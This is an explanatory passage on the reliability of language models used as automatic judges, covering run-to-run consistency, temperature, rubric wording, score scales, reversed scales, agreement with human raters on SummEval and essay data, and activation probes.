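The statistics that compare two scorers can also compare a judge with itself. If a score changes from one run to the next, nothing about the answer explains the difference, and researchers can detect the problem without a single human rating. The same holds if the score moves when someone rewords the rubric without changing its meaning, or asks for a score out of 10 and converts it back. (A new model version can shift scores too, but that amounts to a change of judge.)

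### Sampling and temperature

Repeated runs differ mainly because the software draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p(k) at temperature T = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ p(i)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens. At 0, which the formula doesn't cover, the software always picks the most likely token. The next table shows the effect on the invented probabilities for answer B's detail score from the first section.

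| Temperature | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% | 30% | 5% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 69% | 25% | 1% | 55% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If a judge writes its reasoning before the score, the software samples the reasoning as well. Two runs can then produce different reasoning, which can change the probability of each score.

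### Repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.6. The judges were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters. In the SummaC task, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. In MT-Bench, it picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs. The SummaC values use the nominal version, and the MT-Bench values use the ordinal version, which takes the order of the categories into account.

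| Task | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.326 | 0.628 | 0.788 |
| MT-Bench | 0.265 | 0.507 | 0.563 |

None of the judges reaches an alpha of 0.8. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. Adding worked examples to the SummaC prompt, or telling the judge to think step by step, barely changed the alphas.

The third task, SummEval, used a separate call for each aspect. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave similar coherence and consistency scores across runs, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier infer that self-consistency depends heavily on the aspect. The test set may also contribute to the low fluency alphas. The experts gave most summaries the same high fluency score, and if the judges did too, alpha could be low even though the runs rarely differed.

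*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.587 between repeated samples from GPT-4 on the same collection. GPT-4 therefore agreed with itself less than the human experts agreed with each other, at an alpha of 0.659. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the experts had seen each other's scores.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two answers to each of 29 questions from 1 to 10. Each judge scored every answer 50 times at temperature 1. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single score was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and differences within questions accounted for the other 44.7%.

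Yagubyan attributes the whole 44.7% to random variation between runs. That is probably too much, since the two ICCs imply error shares of about 42% and 23%, and a mixture of the two judges should fall between them. The variance within a question may also include differences between the two judges or between the two answers. Still, the scatter is large, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on average for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so one score for each answer is very weak evidence of which is better.

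These ICCs would be higher on a more varied set of answers. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, and their mean scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

### Repetition at temperature 0

Schreiber and Goldstein got nearly identical scores when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same 100 sentence completions three times at temperature 0. The model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment with human values. The consistency ICC was 0.977, and 94% of the completions got the same score on every run. The sample favoured a high ICC because it contained roughly equal numbers of completions with low, middling and high scores. But the scores also varied little in absolute terms, with an average standard deviation of 0.09 points per completion. When they raised the temperature to 0.3, the scores moved by an average of 0.21 points.

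A judge can give the same answer different scores on repeated runs, even at temperature 0. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven judges twice at temperature 0 with identical prompts. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score both times in 97.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 86.2% and gpt-oss-120B in 78.2%. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lowest rate among the judges was 64.3%. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process requests in different batches. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that token may change. The prompts required written reasoning before the score, which may explain part of the variation.

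Yagubyan found similar results for pairs of answers. At temperature 1, about 14% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. At temperature 0, the share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In the main experiment, the order of the two answers varied at random between trials. If it also varied at temperature 0, some of the remaining differences may come from a preference for the answer shown first.

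Does a judge become less accurate when it always takes the most likely token? Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it does, but their figures are weak evidence for this. On SummaC they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. Without sampling it was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than the average for a single sampled run. For each judge this gap is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs had a clearer effect and raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. (How many repeats are worth their cost depends on how the developer will use the scores.)

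The best temperature may also depend on whether the judge reasons first. Using GPT-3.5, Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten scores for each SummEval summary at various temperatures. Without written reasoning, the correlation with human scores was highest near 0 and fell steadily as the temperature rose. With reasoning, it improved up to a temperature of about 0.5. They suggest that varied explanations make the average more robust because their errors partly cancel, which can't happen when all ten explanations are the same.

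### Perfect repetition and correct scores

Self-consistency only sets an upper limit on how well a judge can match people. A judge that gives every answer a 4 is perfectly consistent but useless. By the square-root formula in the previous section, a judge with a reliability of 0.575 can correlate with human scores at no more than 0.76, even if the human scores contain no errors. With a reliability of 0.977, the limit is 0.99, but the actual correlation can still be anywhere below it.

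Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 100 completions consistently, but its scores and GPT-4.1-mini's were 2.27 points apart on average. At least one of the judges must therefore be wrong by more than 1.1 points on average. Repeating the scoring with either judge alone would not have revealed the gap between them. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%.

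Temperature 0 can also hide a judge's uncertainty. A judge that puts 51% of its probability on a 3 and 49% on a 2 will return a 3 every time, although a trivial change in the prompt could change the score to a 2.

### Rewording the rubric

Researchers disagree about how much of a prompt they can change before it counts as a different test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses only three small changes: typing errors in important words, extra line breaks, and synonyms for verbs and adjectives. If the scores change a lot under these edits, the judge is unreliable even if it matches human ratings. The paper treats a complete rewording, or a new order of the rubric's items, as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests.

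Other studies use a stricter standard, under which any faithful paraphrase of the instructions should produce the same scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores each answer with five similarly worded rubrics. A model then sees one version of the instructions and has to predict whether the score from that version would match the scores from at least three of the five.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini with an original rubric, with the same criteria in reverse order, and with a paraphrase. The scores shifted more under methods that put the rubric straight into the prompt than under the paper's own method, which first converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusts the distribution of the scores. The advantage was smaller when the rubric was short and clear to begin with. A plain rubric may therefore achieve some of the same stability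 without extra machinery. (The order in which a judge scores several aspects in one call is a different matter.)

Changing the wording can also change which of two answers wins. Yagubyan compared a prompt that begins "You are an impartial judge" with one that asks for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and adds step-by-step instructions. Two judges each compared the answers to ten questions 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Taking the majority of 20 trials removes much of the random variation, so repeated runs with a single prompt would not reveal most of this effect. However, the answers were of similar quality, and a majority can change by chance when the vote is nearly even.

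Removing the level descriptions changes the rubric's content, and it has a larger effect than a paraphrase. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), judges rate the similarity of two documents from 0 to 100, with a description for each quarter of the scale. Without these descriptions, the mean score for one type of altered document rose from 81 to 91. The gap between this type and another shrank from 15 points to 7, but the types of alteration stayed in the same order. A developer who only ranks texts might not notice the change, but it would greatly affect which texts score above a cutoff of 85.

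### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rubric influences a verdict independently of the answer. They used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. Four models answered, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a text classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

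This doesn't prove that the judge ignores the answers. Most answers will fail a criterion that demands an exact drug dose because it is hard to meet, so a classifier can learn to predict failure from the criterion's wording even if every verdict is correct. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further experiments to rule out that explanation.

In one experiment, another model wrote a pair of answers for each criterion, one designed to meet it and one designed to violate it. The judge passed the first answer and failed the second in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%, and in 17.8% it failed the first and passed the second. In the other experiment, the answer stayed the same and the criterion changed to its opposite. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of the answers by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama.

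The second result is hard to interpret because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions vaccination neither recommends it nor advises against it. Most of the unchanged verdicts were failures on both criteria, as were 82.4% of all the Gemma answers. The paired answers are better evidence, although the small model that wrote them may sometimes have failed to produce a real contrast, despite the researchers' manual inspection. The software also sampled at temperature 1, and without repeated verdicts on the same items, we can't tell how many of the errors were random.

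The experiments therefore show that one small judge from 2024 often failed to follow a medical criterion. They are weaker evidence about current judges or about scores from 1 to 5. When every answer is scored with the same rubric for relevance, detail and clarity, the rubric can't explain why one answer scores higher than another. A judge that relied on the rubric's wording would instead raise or lower all the scores for an aspect, or make them less sensitive to differences between answers.

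### Five levels, ten or a hundred

Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries on several scales. The table shows Kendall's tau between GPT-4's scores and the human scores, averaged over the four aspects. The single scores come from temperature 0 and the means from ten samples at temperature 1.

| Scale | Single score | Mean of ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
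| 1 to 5 in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Ties may plausibly explain the low figure of 0.339. Suppose the experts' mean scores for two summaries are 3.67 and 4.00. A judge that gives both summaries a 4 gets no credit for the pair, while a judge that scores from 1 to 10 can give them a 7 and an 8. Averaging ten samples also breaks ties, which helps on the scale from 1 to 5. The finer scales have fewer ties to break, and the higher temperature may hurt more than the averaging helps.

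*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that judges agreed least with humans on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas Stureborg and colleagues found the similar scale from 1 to 10 to be the best. Twelve graduate students and six judges scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The absolute-agreement ICC between the humans' mean and the judges' mean was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

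The two designs have little in common:

| | GPT-4 on SummEval, 2024 | Six judges on six benchmarks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,600 summaries | 150 items, including 25 from SummEval |
| Scores allowed | Mostly whole numbers | Fractions on every scale |
| Human reference | The same expert scores from 1 to 5 throughout | New human scores on each scale |
| Temperature | 0 for single scores | 1 |
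| Statistic | Kendall's tau, which uses only the order | ICC, which also counts differences in level |
| Best scale | 1 to 10 | 0 to 5 |

The results don't contradict each other. When a judge can answer 3.5, a scale from 0 to 5 no longer forces ties, so a finer scale loses its main advantage. A judge can also rank summaries better on a scale from 1 to 10 even though its scores are further from the ones people would give.

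The result for the 0-to-5 scale also doesn't hold on every dataset. On SummEval it had the highest ICC, at 0.582, compared with 0.463 for 0 to 10 and 0.567 for 0 to 100. But the 0-to-10 scale was best on MT-Bench, and the 0-to-100 scale was best on a test of sentence similarity. Each comparison used only 25 items. Li and colleagues also varied the temperature for two judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. That spread of 0.080 is wider than the gap of 0.048 between the best and worst scales in the pooled results. The pooled figures average six judges, so they are steadier, but a developer with one judge could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the scale.

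The same judge's scores on different scales are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and calculated each judge's ICC across the three scales. On a test of moral choices, every judge's ICC was above 0.94. On SummEval, the ICC was 0.895 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.597 for Mistral 7B. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of this disagreement would have appeared without any change of scale.

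Neither study shows which scale is best for whole-number aspect scores from a current judge. The older study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newer one tested models with their internal reasoning switched off. A better test would have one judge score the same texts several times on each scale, with and without fractions, and would report both rank correlation and absolute agreement. Until then, a developer who ranks similar answers has some reason to use a finer scale or expected scores. One who compares scores with human ratings from 1 to 5 has more reason to keep that scale.

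### Preferred numbers

A judge scoring from 1 to 100 mostly uses only some of the 100 scores. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this scale. Most were between 70 and 100, and almost none were below 60. Scores peaked at round numbers and at 75, 85 and 95, so 90 and 95 were far more common than 92. People also favour round numbers, and the models may have learned this from human writing.

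The rubric itself can make a judge favour certain scores. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* also stretched a standard rubric with scores from 0 to 5 to a scale from 0 to 100. For the document type that had averaged 81 under the original prompt, the mean fell to 64, and almost half of the pairs scored exactly 66. A score of 66 was the top of the band for the rubric's level 3, so the judge was in effect still using a scale with a few levels.

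A judge's favourite numbers are harder to detect on a scale from 1 to 5, because if it often gives a 4, many of the answers may deserve one. Kim and colleagues describe how Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) have a model generate random numbers, estimate from them which numbers it tends to produce, and use this to correct the probabilities of its scores. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Li, Dou and colleagues (2026) on biases from the order of a rubric, the labels of the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer.

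### When 1 is the best score

Kim and colleagues tested whether the numbers themselves influence the scores by reversing the scale. In the normal prompt, 5 meant excellent and 1 meant very poor. The reversed prompt used the same criteria, but 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. To compare the results, the researchers subtracted each reversed score from 6, so that a 1 became a 5 and a 2 became a 4. After this conversion, a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same scores under both prompts, apart from random variation. A judge that tends to produce 4s whatever they mean would rate many texts good under the normal prompt and poor under the reversed one.

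To allow for random variation, they also ran the normal prompt twice. The difference between the two rates of exact agreement shows how much disagreement the reversal adds. These are the results on SummEval for six of the seven judges, all at temperature 0, with differences calculated from unrounded figures:

| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score after reversal | Difference in percentage points |
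|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma-4-31B gives almost the same scores every time under the normal prompt, so the reversal accounts for nearly all of its changes. Comparing only the scores after reversal hides this and makes it look as robust as GPT-5.4. Its consistency under the normal prompt is weak evidence that it follows the rubric. Across five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them.

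Six of the seven judges were least affected on consistency, where the judge can check each statement against the article. They were most affected on coherence or relevance, which require a more general impression. The seventh judge, GPT-5.4, was most affected on consistency. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that an external standard makes an aspect more robust, but their results for other benchmarks fit this imperfectly. For example, safety was among the most affected categories although its criteria were fairly explicit.

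A reversed scale is unusual, and people might also make mistakes with it. The experiment had no human scorers for comparison, so it can't show that judges are worse than people at using one. Exact agreement also doesn't distinguish a judge that favours certain digits from one that occasionally still treats 5 as the best score. Only the first fault also affects scores on the ordinary scale.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues average the normal score and the converted reversed score. On SummEval and another benchmark with human scores, this improved the rank correlation with the human scores in 13 of 14 cases, though by no more than 0.04. Much of the gain probably comes from averaging two scores instead of using one. They compared the mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores in 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it was never clearly better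 than both. For Gemma-4-31B on SummEval, it was slightly worse than the average of two normal scores.

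## How closely do judges match human raters, aspect by aspect?

A judge can give the same scores every time and still disagree with people, possibly much more on some aspects than on others. Haldar and colleagues measured this disagreement on SummEval with two open models of about 27 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The scores are the rounded expected scores from the first section, with one call per aspect. The prompts quoted the aspect definitions given to SummEval's human raters. They also included the news article, except for fluency, which depends only on the summary's sentences.

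The human reference was the median of the three experts' scores. The table shows ordinal alpha between this median and each judge on 320 test summaries. The other 1,280 were training data for an experiment described below. The last two columns cover all 1,600 summaries and show how well one expert matched the median of the other two, and how well the median of the five crowd workers matched the experts' median.

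| Aspect | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

None of the judges' agreement scores reaches 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff set for tentative conclusions. On fluency, both judges agree with the experts less than they would by chance.

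### The right order at the wrong level

The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the 1,600 summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' median on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. Where they differed from the experts, the judges usually scored lower. The negative alphas reflect these lower scores, not a preference for clumsy summaries. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would have had an alpha just below zero, which is higher than either model's.

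Yet the rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) between the judges' unrounded fluency scores and the experts' was positive, at 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5, compared with 0.38 to 0.44 on the other three aspects. The judges ordered summaries somewhat less well by fluency than by the other aspects, but much better than their alphas suggest.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the experts give nine summaries a 5 and a tenth a 4, while a judge gives the nine a 3 and the tenth a 2. The order is the same, so tau-b is 1. But the judge scores every summary two points below the experts, a larger gap than any between the summaries themselves, and interval alpha is −0.74. In the earlier example, where the judge was always one point too high, alpha was 0.71 because the answers ranged from 1 to 4 and the shift was small by comparison. A judge can order texts correctly and still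 place them wrongly on the scale, and when nearly all the texts are good, alpha depends mostly on placement.

A developer can use human scores to correct placement. Haldar and colleagues used the 1,280 training summaries to fit a rule that converts a judge's expected score into an expert score without reversing the order of any two summaries. On fluency, this raised alpha to 0.29 for both judges. On the other aspects, it lowered alpha in five of six cases, most for Qwen 3.5 on relevance, where it fell from 0.52 to 0.30. The correction is therefore worth checking separately for each aspect.

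The rubric may explain part of the judges' severity on fluency. It defines fluency as freedom from formatting problems, capitalization errors and ungrammatical sentences, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case. Taken literally, this definition would allow hardly any of them a 5. The experts used the same definition but evidently made allowances for the missing capitals, since Haldar and colleagues found that surface features such as capitalization and punctuation can't predict the experts' ratings. Testing whether the missing capitals lowered the judges' scores would require restoring them and having the judges score the summaries again.

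### Which people should a judge match?

The judges look better on some aspects when compared with a single expert than their raw alphas suggest. On coherence, Qwen 3.5 agrees with the experts about as well as one expert agrees with the other two. On relevance, both judges agree with the experts better than a single expert does. On consistency, both do clearly worse than a single expert, although Gemma 3 has its highest alpha on that aspect.

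The comparison slightly favours the judges, because they are compared with the median of three experts, while each expert is compared with the median of the other two. A fourth expert of equal reliability would reach about 0.64 on coherence, 0.77 on consistency, 0.45 on relevance and 0.61 on fluency, according to the formulas for averaged scores in the second section. These estimates are rough because the formulas apply to correlations and means. They suggest that the judges do as well as an expert on relevance, or slightly better. The comparison is also biased against the judges in another way, because the experts' second round of scoring raised their agreement.

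The crowd workers' scores would have led to a very different verdict. The workers agreed with one another fairly well (alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round), but their median was almost unrelated to the experts' on coherence and relevance. On consistency and fluency, alpha between the two medians was negative, partly because the crowd's most common score was 4 on every aspect while the experts mostly gave 5s. If Haldar and colleagues had used the crowd's median as the reference, Gemma 3's alpha for consistency would have been about −0.3 instead of 0.65 over the full collection.

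Which human raters a judge should match depends on what the scores are for. If the scores stand in for an editor's opinion, the judge should match editors. A company that wants to know whether customers find its answers clear should compare the judge with customers, even if a linguist would score the answers differently. SummEval's crowd workers suit neither purpose well, since they barely distinguished between the four aspects. A paper that reports "agreement with humans" should therefore specify who the humans were and what training they had.

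### Expert ratings recovered from a judge's activations

A low alpha can mean either that the model failed to detect a summary's quality or that it detected the quality but still produced the wrong number. To distinguish the two, Haldar and colleagues recorded the judges' activations at the last position of the prompt. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally before it produces a score. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to convert them into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then selected the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated high, or on those they had rated low.

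They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the expert score from these features. For fluency, the probe used 42 features for Gemma 3 and 60 for Qwen 3.5. Its alpha with the experts on the test summaries was 0.56 for Gemma 3 and 0.60 for Qwen 3.5, compared with −0.42 and −0.11 for the judges' own scores. Probes also agreed with the experts more than the judges' own scores did on the other aspects, except for Gemma 3 on consistency, though the gains on relevance were within the margin of error.

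The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the judges were given none. A probe could outperform a judge just by learning that experts mostly give 5s. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained a similar model on the same ratings, but gave it only the judge's probabilities for the five scores. On fluency, this model reached 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5. By this measure, about 80% of the probe's improvement for Gemma 3 and 70% for Qwen 3.5 did not require the activations. The remaining gap of about 0.2 is the evidence that the activations contain information about fluency that the output lacks.

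Even that gap is limited evidence, because summaries of the same articles by the same 16 systems appear in both the training and the test data. A probe could partly learn to recognize a system and its typical quality. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result, because surface features of the text reached an alpha of at most 0.14 and probes worked best with features selected for their own aspect. The experiment doesn't show that the judge uses this information when it produces a score, but it does show that a poor score is weak evidence that a model can't tell fluent text from clumsy text.

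### Essays by language learners

Severity also explains much of the disagreement in a larger study of essays. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open models on three essay collections. One, ELLIPSE, has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with human scores from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on six aspects. The best judge was Llama 3.1 70B, using a prompt that named the aspects but didn't describe the score levels.

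Quadratically weighted kappa mixes order and placement, but the published figures are detailed enough to separate them. The definition in the second section is equivalent to this formula, where the covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

weighted κ = 2 × covariance / [V(human) + V(judge) + (mean difference)²]

The last column of the table estimates what kappa would be if the judge's average were right and everything else stayed the same.

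| Aspect | Weighted kappa | Judge's mean minus human mean | Kappa without the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |

The judge tells better grammar from worse about as well as it distinguishes quality on most other aspects, but it scores grammar a full point too low. Once the mean difference between judge and human scores is removed, agreement ranges from 0.43 to 0.58 across aspects, compared with 0.20 to 0.57 before. The last column therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that of Kucia and colleagues, who conclude that judges match people better on the large-scale quality of an essay, such as cohesion, than on its language.

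A second collection, DREsS, doesn't follow the pattern either. The same judge had its highest kappa on language, at 0.46, and 0.39 on both organization and content. Its average content score was only 0.18 points above the human raters' average, so the low kappa on content can't be explained by severity and reflects disagreement about which essays were better.

The prompt asked for an expert essay grader and didn't mention that the writers were learners. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the judge may therefore have applied a native speaker's standard, while human raters adjusted their expectations. The fluency scores on SummEval may have a similar cause, since the human raters there also seem to have made allowances that the prompt didn't mention. But the essay collections have only one reference score per essay, so we can't tell how closely a second human would have matched it.

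### Interpretation, humour and online research

It is harder for judges and human raters to agree when an aspect calls for interpretation. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* had five models state in one sentence what a speaker in an interview meant. People rated 60 of these sentences on accuracy, nuance and coherence. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used ready-made aspects from Amazon's evaluation service, including faithfulness, correctness and coherence.

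*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* reports that the judge gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top score for coherence. It apparently gave full marks to any sentence without a contradiction, so the score was almost useless as a measure of quality. The judge's faithfulness scores varied more, but they favored literal wording. When one speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model described the speaker as astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation an average of 4.89, while the judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness because it added information the speaker hadn't stated. When another speaker said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model's interpretation described extensive experience as an educator. The human average was 2.22, and the judge gave it a 5.

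The paper also correlates average scores across the five models. The judge's faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human coherence scores, while its coherence scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with them. With five data points, neither figure is reliable. Still, two aspects with the same name can measure different things, so a shared name isn't enough reason for developers to match a judge's aspect to a human one.

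In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score work that people had produced with a chatbot in three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to an employer, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. Each task had four scored aspects, such as amusement and novelty for the acronyms. Three people rated 54 submissions per task. The published correlations are for each task as a whole, not for single aspects.

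| Task | One human with another | Judge with the mean of three humans | Expected for a fourth human with that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues average the first two columns over the tasks, get 0.30 for both, and conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the judge was compared with a mean of three ratings, which is an easier target than the people had. The last column corrects for this with the formulas from the second section. After the correction, the judge did slightly better than a person on the images and about half as well on the other two tasks. With only 54 submissions, the margin of error is nearly 0.3 either way, so the shortfalls on those two tasks could be due to chance, and the claim that the judge is as good as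 a human rater is equally uncertain.

A much larger comparison comes from Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*. German students of economics and medicine researched a question online and wrote a short answer, and two to five trained people rated each of the 631 answers. The analysis covers 103 criteria, counted separately for each question. Most are scored yes or no, but coherence has four levels. The researchers replaced one human rater at a time with a judge and checked whether the group's alpha fell. For 91 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one rater without lowering alpha.

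That is a best case, because the researchers tried about 50 or more combinations on each question and picked the best one for each criterion using the same answers. Some of the successes are therefore probably luck. Of all the replacements they tested, 14.6% left alpha unchanged or raised it. Replacement was also easier where the human raters disagreed. On one question, their alpha for whether the answer reached a clear conclusion was 0.035, and almost any rater could join such a group without lowering its alpha. For coherence, the humans' alpha ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 over the eight questions, even though the definition was the same. It is therefore hard to predict from an aspect's name how well people, or judges, will agree on it.

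### Aspects with something to check

Judges match human raters most closely on aspects they can check against something definite. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judge decided whether proposed formulas met specific scientific requirements, and could run code to test them. On 135 sampled items, its kappa with the majority of five experts was 0.82. When the judge graded formulas against a hidden one, weighted kappa was 0.84. Both figures were within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. The image task fits this pattern, because the judge and the human raters could all see the target.

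People also agree more on such aspects, so part of the judge's higher figure comes from a better human reference. In SummEval, Gemma 3's alpha was highest for consistency, which is scored against a definite standard, the article. But the experts agreed with each other even more, and the judges fell further short of an expert on consistency than on any other aspect except fluency.

A definite standard helps less if the judge needs specialist knowledge to apply it. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested five models with human-written rubrics on four datasets. It reports correlations with human scores of about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and for general instructions to a chatbot, about 0.5 for SummEval, and below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. The high figures need some caution because the evidence the paper cites for them includes a comparison of each judge's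 scores with and without worked examples, which measures self-consistency, not agreement with people.

The judges' coherence scores were close to the human scores for dialogue but further off for summaries. Coherence in dialogue mostly means that a reply follows from what came before, while in a summary it depends on the structure of the whole text.

Some studies report much better results because they measure only how far apart the scores are. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a judge scored the reasoning behind forecasts on several aspects, each from 1 to 5. For 170 events, its scores differed from human ratings by 0.42 points on average, and over 94% were within one point. Those figures would be impressive only if the human scores were spread over the whole scale.

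### When several scores are defensible

All these comparisons treat one human score, or one average, as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when more than one score is reasonable, either because the rubric is ambiguous or because raters have principled disagreements. The SummEval summary about Paul Merson may be such a case, since experts gave it 4, 2 and 3 for fluency. Compared with their average of 3, a judge's score of 2 or 4 counts as wrong, even though one of the experts gave the same score.

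This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that for 60 of 100 answers both a 4 and a 5 are defensible, and the human reference is 4 for all 60. One judge gives these answers a 5 and matches the reference on the other 40. Its exact agreement is only 40%, although all its scores are defensible. Another judge matches the reference on 80 answers and gives the other 20 indefensible scores. Its exact agreement is 80%, so the developer would choose it. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected when the analysis allowed for several correct ratings.

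One remedy is to let human raters mark every score they would accept, and to count how often the judge's score is among them. Another is to publish the individual ratings along with the median. Careless raters also disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that several scores are defensible. Asking the same people to rate some texts again helps to distinguish carelessness from real differences in judgment. The raters probably hold different standards if each person repeats the earlier score, but if the scores change at random, the disagreement is noise that more ratings will reduce.

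Vague descriptions of the score levels add to the problem. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rubric for the complexity of short stories in which a 3 means some complexity without depth "in certain areas", and a 4 means mostly complex with "minor areas lacking depth". Many stories fit both descriptions. The researchers had a model reason to a score several times for each story, kept the reasoning that ended in the human score, and used it to write more specific guidelines. Judges given these guidelines agreed more closely with human scores on stories held back for testing, and more closely with one another.

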